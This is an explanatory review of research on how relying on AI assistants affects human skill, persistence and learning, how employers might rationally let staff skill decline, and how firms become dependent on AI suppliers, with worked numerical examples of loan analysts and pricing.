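| People analysed: AI / no AI | 185 / 120 | 308 / 277 | 85 / 83 |
| Solved after losing AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Solved, never had AI | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped after losing AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, never had AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |

With the fairer comparison, the gap on fractions shrank from 17 points to 6, which is the better estimate, and the difference in skipping could have been chance. The gap was similar among people who had solved all three easy problems, where former AI users solved 78% and the control group 85%. The reading experiment found a larger gap, but with far fewer people.

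Another weakness of the fraction tests is that one of the three final problems had already appeared in the part where the AI group had help. People in the control group had worked on that problem themselves, and had seen the solution if they got it wrong. Some of the gap between the groups may therefore come from remembering that problem.

After the second experiment, the researchers asked the AI group how they had used the assistant.

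| Use of the AI | Share of AI group | Solved in final test | Skipped in final test | Change in solve rate since the easy problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% | −11 points |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% | +5 points |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% | +11 points |
| Control group, no access | – | 77% | 7% | +1 point |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, and the harm was mostly among those who asked for answers. This fits the school experiment. But the table on its own can't show that asking for answers caused the harm, because participants chose how to use the AI.

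People who had the AI but did not use it got 89% of the problems right, compared with 77% for the control group, although both groups worked by themselves. The AI can't have helped the people who ignored it, so they were probably more able or more determined, even though their scores on the easy problems were not clearly different. The people who asked for answers may also have differed in ability or determination from those who asked for hints. A better test would randomly assign people to an assistant that gives only answers or one that gives only hints.

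### Lost skill or lost persistence?

An adult who can add fractions is unlikely to forget how in 10 or 15 minutes. A gap that appears that quickly probably has other causes, and one may be that people stopped trying.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much skipping contributed to the gap. In the first experiment, former AI users attempted 80% of the final problems and solved 57%, so they got about 71% of their attempts right, compared with about 83% for the control group. If they had skipped as rarely as the control group and kept their 71% success rate, they would have solved about 63% of the problems, closing 6 points of the 17-point gap. In the second experiment, the same calculation closes a little over 2 points of the 6-point gap.

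Skipping therefore accounts for somewhat more than a third of the gap in both, though this is only a rough estimate. People may have skipped problems they would have got wrong anyway, which would make the true share smaller. They may also have attempted other problems carelessly, in which case lost effort would matter more than the skip rate suggests.

Lack of practice is another likely cause. Liu and colleagues chose fractions partly because people get better at them with practice. By the final test, the control group had just solved a dozen or so problems by hand, while many of the AI users had solved none. The AI users may have lost no skill and just not warmed up. This explanation fits the reading experiment less well, since five short passages give an adult little practice. The rise in skipping in that experiment, from 1% to 8%, suggests more that people made less effort.

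Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why AI might make people less persistent. Instant answers may change how long people think a problem should take, so working alone feels harder. People who get answers from AI also miss the chance to find out what they can do themselves. The first effect could grow with use, because each problem handed to the AI makes the next one feel more tiring to do alone.

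Some independent evidence supports the idea that AI changes how hard work feels. In *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave people 24 short tasks, such as summarising an article or naming Olympic medallists. Those with GPT-4o took about as long overall as those without it, but rated the work 0.61 points less demanding on a seven-point scale. However, Yu and colleagues did not take the AI away, so their study doesn't show whether unaided work felt harder afterwards.

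The cause matters to an employer. A loan analyst who has lost persistence might recover after an hour, or as soon as her bonus depends on the result, but one who no longer knows how to read a set of accounts needs training. Liu's participants earned the same whether they tried or not, so they had less reason to persist than most people do at work. Researchers could test for lost effort by paying some participants for each correct answer, and for lack of practice by giving others a few warm-up problems, then seeing which closes the gap.

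The three experiments give good evidence that using AI for answers can hurt people's performance in the next few minutes, but only weak evidence of deskilling.

### Cases where people kept or gained skill

The strongest contrary evidence from a workplace comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond studied 5,172 support agents whose company introduced an AI assistant in stages over several months. The company had trained the assistant on text from its best performers. Agents using it resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and the least skilled and experienced resolved 30% more. Riva and colleagues report that agents kept part of that gain when the system went down.

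A worker can come to depend on an AI assistant while also getting better at the job without it. Suppose a support agent resolved 2.0 issues an hour before the assistant arrived, resolves 2.3 with it, and manages 2.1 during an outage. She loses about 9% of her output without the assistant, so she depends on it somewhat, but she still resolves more issues on her own than she did before it arrived.

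Outages are a useful test because agents don't choose when they happen. But they are usually short, and an agent who expects the system back within the hour may work differently from one who has lost it permanently. The evidence also comes from one company and one occupation.

The results probably differ from those of the fraction experiments because people saw different things on their screens. An agent reads good replies to angry customers all day and can use the same approach next time, whereas reading that the answer is 11/20 teaches someone almost nothing about fractions.

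Students can also learn from AI. In a supervised experiment by Contractor and Reyes, described by Riva and colleagues, undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay, some of them with ordinary generative AI. Those with AI scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on tests they took alone, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 61st. They still had an advantage a week later, and it was larger for those who had asked the AI to explain ideas than for those who had asked it to write. As in the other studies, students chose how to use the AI.

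Kestin and colleagues designed an AI tutor around established teaching methods and tested it with 194 physics undergraduates. Each student took one lesson with the tutor and another in an active-learning class, where students work on problems instead of listening to a lecture. They learned more with the tutor, and in less time. The trial tested a carefully built tutor over two lessons in one course, so it provides little evidence about office workers using a general chatbot.

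In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), participants completed a work task with or without AI, then answered questions about it without AI. Having used AI did not detectably harm their answers, and less-educated participants did modestly better if they had used it. But the questions were about the problem they had just worked on, so remembering the AI's answer could have helped. The researchers therefore describe the gain as something that carries over and avoid calling it learning.

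Experience seems to affect who still benefits after the AI is taken away. Autor and colleagues followed 133 patent lawyers at 11 firms for three months. A custom AI tool improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers'. In a later task without AI, marking up a draft, the lawyers who had used the tool did better, but the gains were concentrated among the seniors, and the juniors gained nothing on average. Riva and colleagues list this as a working paper on a single profession. If the result holds up, it counts against the idea that AI always erodes experienced people's skills, since senior lawyers worked better alone after three months with the tool. It also suggests that a junior lawyer's improved drafts are a poor guide to how much she has learned.

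These results fit with the findings of harm better than they first appear to. People tended to learn less when the AI gave them a finished answer they could use without understanding it, and more when they studied an explanation or a good example. The school experiment is the best evidence for this, because the researchers decided which students got hints. But most of these studies used chat assistants, which give people something to read, and an AI agent that completes the whole task may give them only the result.

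### Years of use, recovery and the value of the skill

Most of these studies covered minutes or weeks. The studies of endoscopists and patent lawyers covered months, and the study of cancer specialists covered a year. Only the accountants had used their software for over a decade, and that software wasn't AI. A 6-point gap after 15 minutes isn't enough to predict the effect after five years. The effect could grow with each session, level off, or fade as people get used to switching between working with AI and working alone.

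*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports a study that repeatedly tested people over several weeks as they used AI to check claims. Their accuracy before they got help in each session did not detectably improve, and their accuracy on new claims straight after using AI declined from week to week. The decline is a hint that effects can build up, but several weeks is short compared with a career. Longer trials need people who will work without AI for years, and METR has already found that programmers are reluctant to work without it even for a single experiment.

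A single test after withdrawal doesn't show how quickly people recover. Researchers could find out by testing former AI users again after a period of unaided work. If the Polish doctors returned to 28% after a week without the system, the hospital could deal with the problem through its rota. If they needed six months, it would have to plan for long periods of poorer care whenever the system failed.

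Whether a lost skill matters depends on whether people still need it. Most adults can leave fractions to a calculator, but Liu and colleagues point out that children need them to learn algebra. For the doctors, the loss mattered at once because they still examined some patients without AI. At their old detection rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients. If every clinic had the system every day, far fewer patients would depend on a doctor's ability to find adenomas without it.

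She might still need the skill to judge what the system flags and notice what it misses. Similarly, the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's experiment who had used the assistant did particularly badly at finding errors, a skill developers need for reviewing AI-written code even if the AI is always available.

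## Why employers let human skill run down

In the models of delegation and skill loss described earlier, nobody plans ahead. But even a bank that plans ahead and knows exactly how fast its loan analysts will lose skill may choose to use so much AI that the analysts end up less productive than they were before it bought the software.

### Trading later skill for output now

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, show how this can be a rational choice. In their model, an employer decides what share of a worker's job goes through AI. That share, u, affects her output now and her unaided skill, S, later:

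output = (1 − u) × S + (α + β × S − γ × u) × u

rate of change of S = κ × [(1 − u) × M − S]

The first part of the output equation is the work the employee does herself. α is what the AI adds no matter who uses it, and β is how much more it adds for each unit of her skill. γ makes each extra bit of AI use less valuable than the last, because people hand over the easiest tasks first. M is the highest skill she can reach, and κ is how fast she learns and forgets.

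The employer wants to maximize total future output, but it discounts later years at a rate δ, giving them less weight. A rate of 0.1 corresponds roughly to planning ten years ahead, and a rate of 0.3 to planning just over three.

In the simplest case, β is 1, so a novice and a veteran gain equally from using the AI. Suppose γ, M and α are also 1, and κ is 0.3. These values are illustrative, not estimates. A unit of skill produces one unit of output a year. Skill fades by 30% a year and the employer discounts future output by 10% a year, so that unit is worth 1/(0.3 + 0.1) = 2.5 today. A worker who put all her work through the AI would lose 0.3 units of skill a year, worth 0.75. The employer therefore adopts the AI only if α is above 0.75. With α at 1, the best level of use is (1 − 0.75)/2, or 12.5% of her work.

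The table starts with a fully skilled worker whose output without AI is 1.0. Human dependence is the share of long-run output she would lose if the AI disappeared.

| AI productivity (α) | Discount rate | AI use | Output at first | Long-run skill | Long-run output | Human dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.1 | 12.5% | 1.109 | 0.875 | 0.984 | 11% |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | 25% | 1.188 | 0.750 | 0.938 | 20% |
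| 1.5 | 0.1 | 37.5% | 1.422 | 0.625 | 1.047 | 40% |
| 1.5 | 0.3 | 50% | 1.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 | 50% |

In the first row, output jumps 11% when the bank adopts the AI. It then declines as the analyst loses skill, drops below its original level after about seven years, and ends up permanently 1.6% below it. The bank accepts this because the gains come first and, at a discount rate of 0.1, outweigh all the later losses by about 16% of one year's original output.

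Caosun and Aral call the permanent shortfall *steady-state loss*. At a discount rate of 0.1, it occurs when α is between 0.75 and 1.25. At 0.3, the range widens to between 0.5 and 1.5. A less patient employer therefore adopts weaker tools, but needs a stronger one to end up better off.

The third row has no shortfall, and output ends up 4.7% higher than before. But the analyst has lost over a third of her skill, and an outage would cut the bank's output by 40%. The better tool has made the bank richer and much more dependent on it. That dependence also matters when the supplier next sets its price.

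A bank that adopted the AI for its early gains would not want to go back, either. If it stopped using the AI after settling into the first row, output would fall at once from 0.984 to 0.875. Skill would recover by half the remaining gap every 2.3 years, but output would take about seven years to get back to 0.984.

The result can be more extreme if the returns to AI use diminish slowly. With γ at 0.15, α at 1.1 and a discount rate of 0.1, the employer hands everything over to AI, human skill falls to zero, and long-run output settles at 0.95.

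β changes who loses skill. When it is above 1, as it might be for a consultant who knows what to ask, skilled people get more out of the AI and use it more. Heavy use then wears down the skill that made it worthwhile, so use falls again and everyone with the same potential ends up at the same level. When β is well below 1, the least skilled gain most from the AI and use it most, and a workforce can split permanently. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, the highest possible skill is 5. People who start below about 1.67 lose all their skill, and people who start above it reach 5. This resembles the split in Huang and Vishnoi's model, but here the decision-maker sees it coming.

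Planning ahead protects skill if skilled people can do something valuable that AI can't. In *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps*, Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues (2026) model a worker who meets training tasks, repetitive tasks and entirely new problems. A low-skilled worker earns 10 from doing a training task herself and 15 from giving it to the AI. She should still do it herself, because it builds the skill to solve new problems, each of which earns 100 when a highly skilled worker handles it and only 1 when the AI does. She should use the AI for repetitive tasks, which teach her little. The numbers are invented, and the case for practice would weaken if the AI became good at new problems too.

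Caosun and Aral's model also assumes that using AI always displaces practice and never teaches anything. The customer-support agents who worked better during AI outages than they had before getting an AI assistant don't fit that assumption. The model doesn't account for workers replacing a fading skill with a new one, either. Its results therefore apply best to jobs where people hand the thinking over to AI and get back a finished product.

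### When the loss falls on the worker

Accepting a steady-state loss can be reasonable. An analyst who worked for herself might choose the first row of the table, knowing it leads to that loss, because she values the good years more than what she loses later. The problem changes when one person chooses how much AI to use and another loses the skill.

Caosun and Aral define the *augmentation trap* as a case in which adopting AI lowers a worker's lifetime welfare, measured at her own discount rate. A worker who chooses how much she uses AI and understands the consequences can't be in the trap, because she could have chosen not to use it at all.

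Suppose the analyst's discount rate is 0.1 and α is 1. If the bank's rate is 0.3, it chooses 25% AI use and she breaks even, with the gains of the first four and a half years just covering the losses after that. If the bank's rate is 0.5, it chooses 31%. Her skill then falls to 0.69 and she loses the equivalent of about a fifth of a year's original output over her lifetime, though the bank still counts the decision as a gain.

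Even a patient employer can create the trap if the worker's skill is worth something to her outside this job, because the employer has no reason to count that value. Her skill might get her a better post elsewhere or let her take on private work. If both discount rates are 0.1, she is worse off whenever each unit of skill is worth more than about a sixth of a unit of output a year to her outside the job.

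In these calculations, the analyst receives the full value of what she produces. On a fixed salary, she would get none of the early gain. Her loss might come years later, when she applied for another job with less skill than she would otherwise have had.

The bank's owners can also lose, because a manager who expects to move on in three years gets credit for the higher output and leaves before it drops. Caosun and Aral suggest testing this by randomly assigning managers either short-term bonuses or bonuses based on several years' results. If they are right, managers with short-term bonuses should use more AI and their staff should lose more skill, though only where AI use is close to the range that causes long-run losses.

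High staff turnover has much the same effect as impatience. If a fifth of the bank's analysts leave every year, the bank loses part of any skill it has preserved. A bank with a discount rate of 0.1 might then behave roughly as though its rate were 0.3.

### Which analysts to keep in practice

The bank can treat its analysts differently from one another. In *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) ask which workers an employer would keep practised if it needed them mainly when the AI fails.

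In each of the two periods in their model, the employer chooses a worker's *engagement*, the share of the work that goes through her rather than being left to the AI. Every worker in the model is less productive than a working AI, so engagement lowers current output, but it also maintains the skill the employer will need if the AI fails in the next period.

In one of their examples, the AI has a capability of 0.5, meaning it correctly completes half of a standard workload when it works. It is unavailable or unsuitable 45% of the time in the first period and 35% in the second. Three analysts with different levels of unaided skill would fare as follows.

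| Analyst's skill now | Engagement the bank chooses | Her skill next period | Her skill next period with no engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 100% | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| 0.25 | 61% | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 0.40 | 0% | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The bank aims to have everyone at about 0.25. It puts the weakest analyst to work on everything and lets the strongest one sit idle and get slightly worse.

If the bank only needs more cover for failures, it is cheaper to raise the skill of its weakest analysts. An extra unit of skill is worth the same to the bank during a failure whoever has it, but the model assumes that pay rises faster at the top of the skill range. Suppose analysts with skills of 20, 40, 60 and 80 earn $30,000, $38,000, $50,000 and $68,000. Raising the weakest analyst's skill by 20 points adds $8,000 to the wage bill, while raising someone from 60 to 80 adds $18,000.

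Singh and colleagues' second reason is that weaker workers learn more from each hour of engagement. In their equations, though, an hour of a weaker worker's engagement also reduces output more, by the same proportion. The two effects cancel out, so the result depends on how steeply pay rises with skill. In a bank where pay rose evenly with skill, this reason to favour the weakest would disappear.

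In this example, the bank's interest in fallback weakens quickly as the AI becomes more reliable. If the bank expected the AI to fail 30% of the time in the second period instead of 35%, its target would drop from 0.25 to 0.08. Every analyst would stay above that without practice, so the bank would engage none of them. The drop is so sharp partly because pay in the example rises only a little faster at the top than at the bottom. A more capable AI in the second period would make no difference, because its output when it works doesn't depend on the analysts' skill.

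A more reliable AI also makes skill harder to maintain, because people get less practice at taking over. With the same learning and forgetting rates, an analyst needs 57% engagement to keep her skill steady when the AI fails 45% of the time, and 92% when it fails 5% of the time. As the AI improved, the bank would have to give up more to keep her ready, even though it would need her less often.

### What changes when analysts can leave

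An analyst who can choose between employers may care what a job will teach her. In the second half of their paper, Singh and colleagues model two identical employers competing for workers. Both pay the same market rate for a given level of skill, as firms with salary bands often do, so they compete on how much practice a job offers.

When workers can change employers, the stronger ones may get that practice instead of the weaker ones. In the pay example, raising skill from 60 to 80 is worth $18,000 a year to an analyst, while raising it from 20 to 40 is worth $8,000. The pay scale that makes the stronger analyst an expensive fallback also gives her more reason to move to a bank that keeps her in practice, so practice is a good way to attract her. The bank loses less by having her do the work herself, because her work is closer in quality to the AI's.

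Singh and colleagues prove the reversal only for workers whose skill is fairly close to the AI's, and it requires workers to care enough about what they will learn. If most analysts choose a bank for its location or hours, each bank gets little advantage from building skill and loses some of that skill when people leave, so it invests less than a bank whose analysts couldn't move.

Identical employers may end up behaving differently. In one example, one firm engages its workers fully and the other doesn't engage them at all. Some workers then change jobs, so the second firm benefits from skill that the first one paid for. It earns 7.73 per worker, compared with 7.47 for the first.

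In the model, a more capable AI leads employers to engage people more, because workers are assumed to learn in proportion to how far the AI is ahead of them. A more reliable AI may raise or lower engagement, because people in the model learn best when they see the AI work well on some cases and have to manage alone on others. In one example, engagement peaks when the AI fails about half the time.

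The result for capability may depend on what people learn from the AI. A more capable AI that only gives finished answers would probably teach an ambitious analyst little, so it would give her no extra reason to take the job. When Singh and colleagues instead assumed that people learn only from the AI's successes or only from its failures, the peak in engagement weakened or disappeared.

### Paying people to stay alert

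An analyst is supposed to take over when the software stops and to notice when it is running but wrong. Bastani and Cachon's 2025 working paper, *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox*, examines what it costs to motivate her to stay vigilant. As Singh and colleagues summarise it, this vigilance becomes too expensive as AI becomes more reliable, so a firm may prefer a less reliable system.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how. Checking a loan file takes effort that the analyst values at $2 and always catches an error, and an uncaught error costs the bank $5,000. The bank can't see whether she checked, so it pays her a bonus for each file that turns out correct. If the AI is wrong on 10% of files, checking raises her chance of a bonus by 10 percentage points, so the bonus has to be at least $20 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong on 1% of files, the bonus has to be at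 least $200, because she would get it 99% of the time without checking.

| AI error rate | Bonus needed per file | Expected loss per file if nobody checks | What the bank does | Cost to the bank per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $20 | $500 | Pays for checking | $20 |
| 1% | $200 | $50 | Accepts the errors | $50 |
| 0.1% | $2,000 | $5 | Accepts the errors | $5 |

The bank does worse with the AI that is wrong 1% of the time than with the one that is wrong 10%. The better AI makes so few mistakes that it costs too much to keep the employee who checks its work attentive, but its mistakes are still costly overall. At a low enough error rate, the bank no longer needs her to check.

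Checking is expensive here because the bank can't record which errors she catches. It pays for correct files instead, and most of them are correct because of the AI. If the bank could record each error she caught and pay $200 for that alone, checking would cost an average of $2 a file, even with the AI that makes errors in 1% of files.

Workers may also ease off too much even when there is no conflict over pay. Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026), in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, find that improving the quality of an AI's output while leaving its reliability unchanged can lower productivity. Suppose an analyst uses an AI that is useful on 80 of 100 files and fails on the other 20. A new version raises the value of the 80 from 10 to 10.5 each, a gain of 40. But if she relaxes on every file because she can't tell where the AI will fail, the value of the other 20 might drop from 8 to 5 each,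 a loss of 60. This result holds only for work where the value of extra effort falls quickly as the AI contributes more, so that people cut back by more than the AI adds.

### Juniors who never learn the job

An employer that lets its own analysts' skills decline suffers some of the harm, but it has much less reason to worry about the skills of people it never hires.

Junior analysts learn by reading ordinary applications, which are also the easiest ones to give to software. Yang and colleagues point out that a firm can save money by keeping only senior staff and AI, but then be unable to function when those staff retire. A firm might foresee this and still not train anyone, because it expects to hire experienced people from elsewhere. If every bank does the same, there will eventually be no experienced people to hire.

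In principle, juniors could pay for their own training by accepting lower wages. Suppose a bank pays a junior analyst $55,000 a year, the same as she could earn in a job that teaches her nothing, and software could do her work for $40,000. If the year's experience would add $25,000 to her later earnings, she should be willing to work for anything over $30,000, and the bank should be willing to hire her for anything under $40,000.

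Economists disagree about how often such a bargain would fail. Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, compare three other models of training with their own. In one by Garicano and Rayo, training continues as long as the expert and the novice together gain more from it than it costs to take the novice on. In one by Enrique Ide, novices can't afford to accept a low enough wage. If the junior analyst needs $45,000 to pay her rent, or the law requires the bank to pay that much, she won't get the job even though both sides would gain from the training. In the third, by Friebel and colleagues, the mix of junior and senior staff changes over time, with firms swinging between having many juniors and having many mid-level staff.

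In a model by Afrouzi and colleagues, people learn faster when human workers do more of the tasks in their line of work. Once they have learned enough, they become managers, who use their skill and the same technology to create new tasks. A firm ignores how its automation slows learning, because workers can take what they learn to other firms. One junior worker can't solve this by accepting lower pay, because the cut would be too small to change how a whole firm works.

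If people can learn a lot on the job, the same economy can settle into either of two patterns. In the first, firms automate little. Junior pay is lower, but people learn quickly, and many become skilled managers who create more work that juniors can learn from. In the second, firms automate much more and people learn little or nothing. People entering work are better off over their lifetimes in the first pattern, but firms earn about the same profits in both, so they would feel little pressure to leave the second.

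In the first pattern, cheaper AI helps managers create new tasks, which speeds up learning and raises welfare. In the second, it removes more of the work juniors learn from, until learning stops. Afrouzi and colleagues call this a *human-capital trap*. They warn that a general tax on AI could backfire, since it would also discourage managers from using AI to create new work.

The model doesn't predict which pattern an economy will end up in. If people can learn only a little on the job, there is only one possible outcome and no such trap. Afrouzi and colleagues also cite research that supports the hopeful outcome. It found that firms investing heavily in AI grew mainly by developing new products rather than by replacing workers.

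### Are employers already hiring fewer beginners?

The best-known evidence is a study of American payroll records by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, updated in August 2026. According to *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026), the study found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to generative AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations. The gap was 15% a year earlier, and experienced workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap.

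Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of young people fell by 11% in the more exposed two-fifths of occupations and rose by 10% in the rest. About half of the 19% gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. Some of the young people who took those jobs may have wanted the exposed ones. If so, part of the gap reflects young people taking different jobs, and 19% overstates how many are missing from employment altogether.

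Several details fit the idea that firms are automating the work of beginners. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, and employment was flat or rising where they use it to help with their work. Firms mostly adjusted by hiring fewer people, and pay changed little. Young workers did worst in jobs that rely on knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures. Job advertisements on Indeed followed a similar pattern, with entry-level postings down 7.5% in the year to May 2026 and senior postings up 14.7%.

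Remote work is another possible explanation. The jobs most exposed to AI are mainly office jobs, many of which people can do from home, and employers may hire fewer beginners because they are harder to train remotely. Catrinescu notes that the European Central Bank attributes most of the weakness in euro area youth employment to a cooling economy. The bank says the evidence can't yet separate the effects of AI from those of remote work. The OECD considers language models to have a limited role in young people's difficulties. American employers surveyed in spring 2026 planned to hire 5.6% more new graduates, although they had planned a 2.4% cut the previous autumn.

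Payroll records also can't show whether training has suffered, because firms could hire fewer juniors and teach them better, or hire the same number and give them nothing to learn from. The records do show that fewer young people are getting into these occupations relative to others, which would be the first sign of the problem described in the models.

A manager could cut junior hiring today and see no damage to output for years. Catrinescu extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff. In the main version, junior employment bottoms out in 2027. Juniors with AI then take over some senior work, and their share of the workforce rises from 58% to 66% by 2035. The firm loses no output until 2032, when it starts to run short of seniors. By 2035 it can't do 1.5% of its work, and by 2050 it can't do 9%. These dates depend on an assumption about how fast AI absorbs expert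 knowledge, for which Catrinescu has no measured rate.

### Losing knowledge that everyone uses

An analyst who works out why a type of business keeps defaulting helps her own bank, and may help others if she mentions it at a conference or writes it up for a trade journal. If software answers the question for her, she has no discovery to share.

Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar modelled this loss in 2026. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) restates and criticises their model. The model distinguishes *general knowledge*, such as how diseases work, from *context-specific knowledge*, such as one patient's symptoms. Each makes the other more useful. When a doctor works through a hard case, she learns about the patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know. She has no reason to count the benefit to other doctors when deciding how hard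 to think.

When AI gives good advice about a patient, the clinician has less reason to make the effort to learn for herself. General knowledge then grows more slowly than it goes out of date, and eventually the AI's advice gets worse too, because it draws on the same knowledge. If people cut their effort sharply enough, society can end up with very little general knowledge. More accurate AI helps at first, but beyond some point it may do more harm than good.

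Kallel and El Louadi reduce this to a simple equation, in which the stock of general knowledge settles at the level where people add as much each year as goes out of date. If 10% goes out of date each year and people add 0.08, the stock settles at 0.8. If better AI halves people's contributions, it settles at 0.4. If people instead keep up 90% of their contributions, it settles at 0.72.

How much effort people withdraw is therefore crucial. Kallel and El Louadi's most important objection is that the original paper doesn't measure it. They expect it to vary widely. Doctors and lawyers have licences and reputations to protect, so they may keep thinking hard, while people whose work nobody checks may not.

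They also question the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has given biologists many new results. In the example, if people halved their contributions but AI added 0.04 a year, the stock would return to 0.8. AI could also help people share what they learn, for example by helping a doctor turn a difficult case into a published report.

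Their other objections are weaker or concern different matters. They argue that the model can't represent new kinds of knowledge that AI may create. They also point out that people have raised similar fears about new technologies since Socrates worried that writing would weaken memory. They acknowledge that those false alarms don't settle the present case, because AI can replace a step of reasoning, while writing only stored its results. Finally, they doubt that governments could get developers to limit the accuracy of AI, which is one of the remedies that follow from the model. That is a good objection to the remedy, but it doesn't make the problem less likely.

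The most direct evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite research finding that the number of questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Catrinescu reports that monthly questions fell from over 200,000 at their peak in 2014 to about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before language models existed, so AI didn't cause all of it. Programmers may also be having the same discussions in private chats and company documents, where the knowledge still exists but outsiders can't use it.

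In *The AI Skill Trap*, Cai (2026) suggests that the loss of human skill could also hold back AI. In this model, AI learns from records of what workers do. A worker who relies on her own judgement adds new information to those records, while one who copies the AI mostly repeats information the AI already had. Nobody takes this into account when deciding how much to use AI, so people use it too much. Making the AI twenty times more efficient at processing data barely helps, because the missing information isn't in the records.

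Cai's argument depends on AI needing new human data. The argument is weaker in fields such as formal mathematics, where a system can check its own answers and learn from the results. It applies best to work like strategy or clinical judgement, where nobody finds out for months whether a decision was right.

Cai also estimates how much society would gain if someone could set everyone's AI use, taking the shared data into account. If all new workers start with little skill, average AI use would fall from 88% to 39%, and annual welfare would eventually be about 12% higher. But output would first drop while people rebuilt their skills. Once Cai counts those years and discounts the later ones, the gain shrinks to about 0.3%.

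## Dependence on the companies that supply the AI

A bank whose analysts have lost skill is less able to work without AI when its software supplier raises the price or stops the service. The bank can also become tied to the supplier, however skilled its analysts are, by building its procedures around one model and letting the supplier store records that it can't move elsewhere.

### How a firm becomes tied to one supplier

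Suppose the loan desk has spent a year adapting to one language model. Staff have written instructions that produce summaries in the right format, set rules for which files the model may close, and tested the results on old applications. A rival's model might be just as good, but it would respond differently to the same instructions, so the bank would have to repeat much of that work. In *OpenAI is cutting Cursor off*, Popular AI (2026) similarly warns programmers whose prompts, rules, tests and stored memory work only with one supplier's model on one platform.

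Even moving to a newer model from the same supplier takes some work. According to TecAdmin's developer guide *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), most programs will need only a new model name when OpenAI retires GPT-5, but some settings that GPT-5 accepts will cause problems with its replacements. Any version that a customer has fine-tuned, meaning trained further on its own examples, will stop working on the same day as the original. The bank would still have its examples, but it would have to train another model on them and check the results again.

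Stored histories create a different kind of dependence. Dorri and Zwick use the term *memory power asymmetry* for a relationship in which one side can record, retrieve and combine the shared past far better than the other. In one of their examples, a customer disputes a refused loan and the provider cites archived conversations, while the customer has no comparable record. A bank could be in the same position as that customer if it disagreed with its AI supplier about who caused a bad decision and only the supplier had the full logs.

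A user who leaves a supplier also loses what Dorri and Zwick call memory capital, such as the adjustments and background knowledge that the system has built up. They predict this loss will help leading suppliers keep customers unless people can take their histories with them. They are writing about consumers, but a bank that has spent years correcting its software faces much the same problem.

How much the bank could take with it depends on where the supplier keeps the history. Dorri and Zwick distinguish between records kept outside a model and knowledge held in its weights, the numbers it learns in training. The bank could export a list of 2,000 corrections, including the caterer's January closure, and give it to a rival's model. It couldn't export what the supplier's model had learned from training unless the supplier handed over the weights. A right to copy its data would therefore solve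 only part of the bank's problem.

Firms may also struggle to predict what they will need from a supplier. Schmitt (2025), in *Organizing at the Artificial Intelligence Frontier*, compared organisations that had introduced AI in their customer-service centres. Because AI can respond differently to the same input, managers did not always know which resources the AI would need or when. Schmitt used resource dependence theory to identify three ways of organising around this uncertainty: an "AI Business Unit", an "AI Team" and an "AI Stream". A comparison of a few cases can't show which structure leaves a firm least dependent. The uncertainty probably helps suppliers, since a customer can't fix a price in advance for something it doesn't know it will need.

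### How much the supplier can charge

Suppose a firm produces output worth 100 a year with supplier A's AI. With supplier B's, it would produce 90 but pay B 10 and spend 15 on switching, which leaves 65. With no AI, its staff would produce 70. Wages are the same in every case. Working without AI is therefore the firm's best alternative to A, so A can charge up to 30 before the firm would do better to leave.

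The most A can charge = output with A − the larger of:

- output with B − B's price − switching cost
- unaided output

| Situation | What the firm would keep with B | Unaided output | The most A can charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled staff, B available | 65 | 70 | 30 |
| Skilled staff, no B | – | 70 | 30 |
| Skill lost, B available | 65 | 50 | 35 |
| Skill lost, no B | – | 50 | 50 |

When workers' output without AI falls from 70 to 50, supplier A can charge 5 more if supplier B is available and 20 more if it isn't. Human skill therefore protects a firm most when rival suppliers are weak or likely to fail at the same time as its own supplier.

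The calculation includes the whole switching cost in one year. A firm that expected to stay with B for three years could spread the cost over that time, at 5 a year, so it would keep 75 a year with B. A could then charge at most 25, whether unaided staff could produce 70 or 50. Lowering the switching cost would have the same effect. As long as B is available, a firm can protect itself from a high price without having its staff practise working unaided.

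Before the firm chose a supplier, A could have charged at most 20. The firm would have had to set up either system, so the setup cost favoured neither, and B would have left the firm with 80 before that cost. Once the firm has set up A's system, A can charge up to 30, and then up to 35 if the firm's staff lose skill. A supplier can therefore afford to offer a low price at first, and a customer that expects the price to rise should ask for a cap on later prices.

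These limits are not predictions, because a supplier rarely knows what each customer's alternatives are worth and usually charges many customers the same price. Customers can also resist price changes. In July 2026, Anthropic planned to remove Claude Fable 5, then its most powerful widely available model, from ordinary subscriptions and charge for each use. After complaints online, it delayed the change for existing subscribers by a few days, according to Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026).

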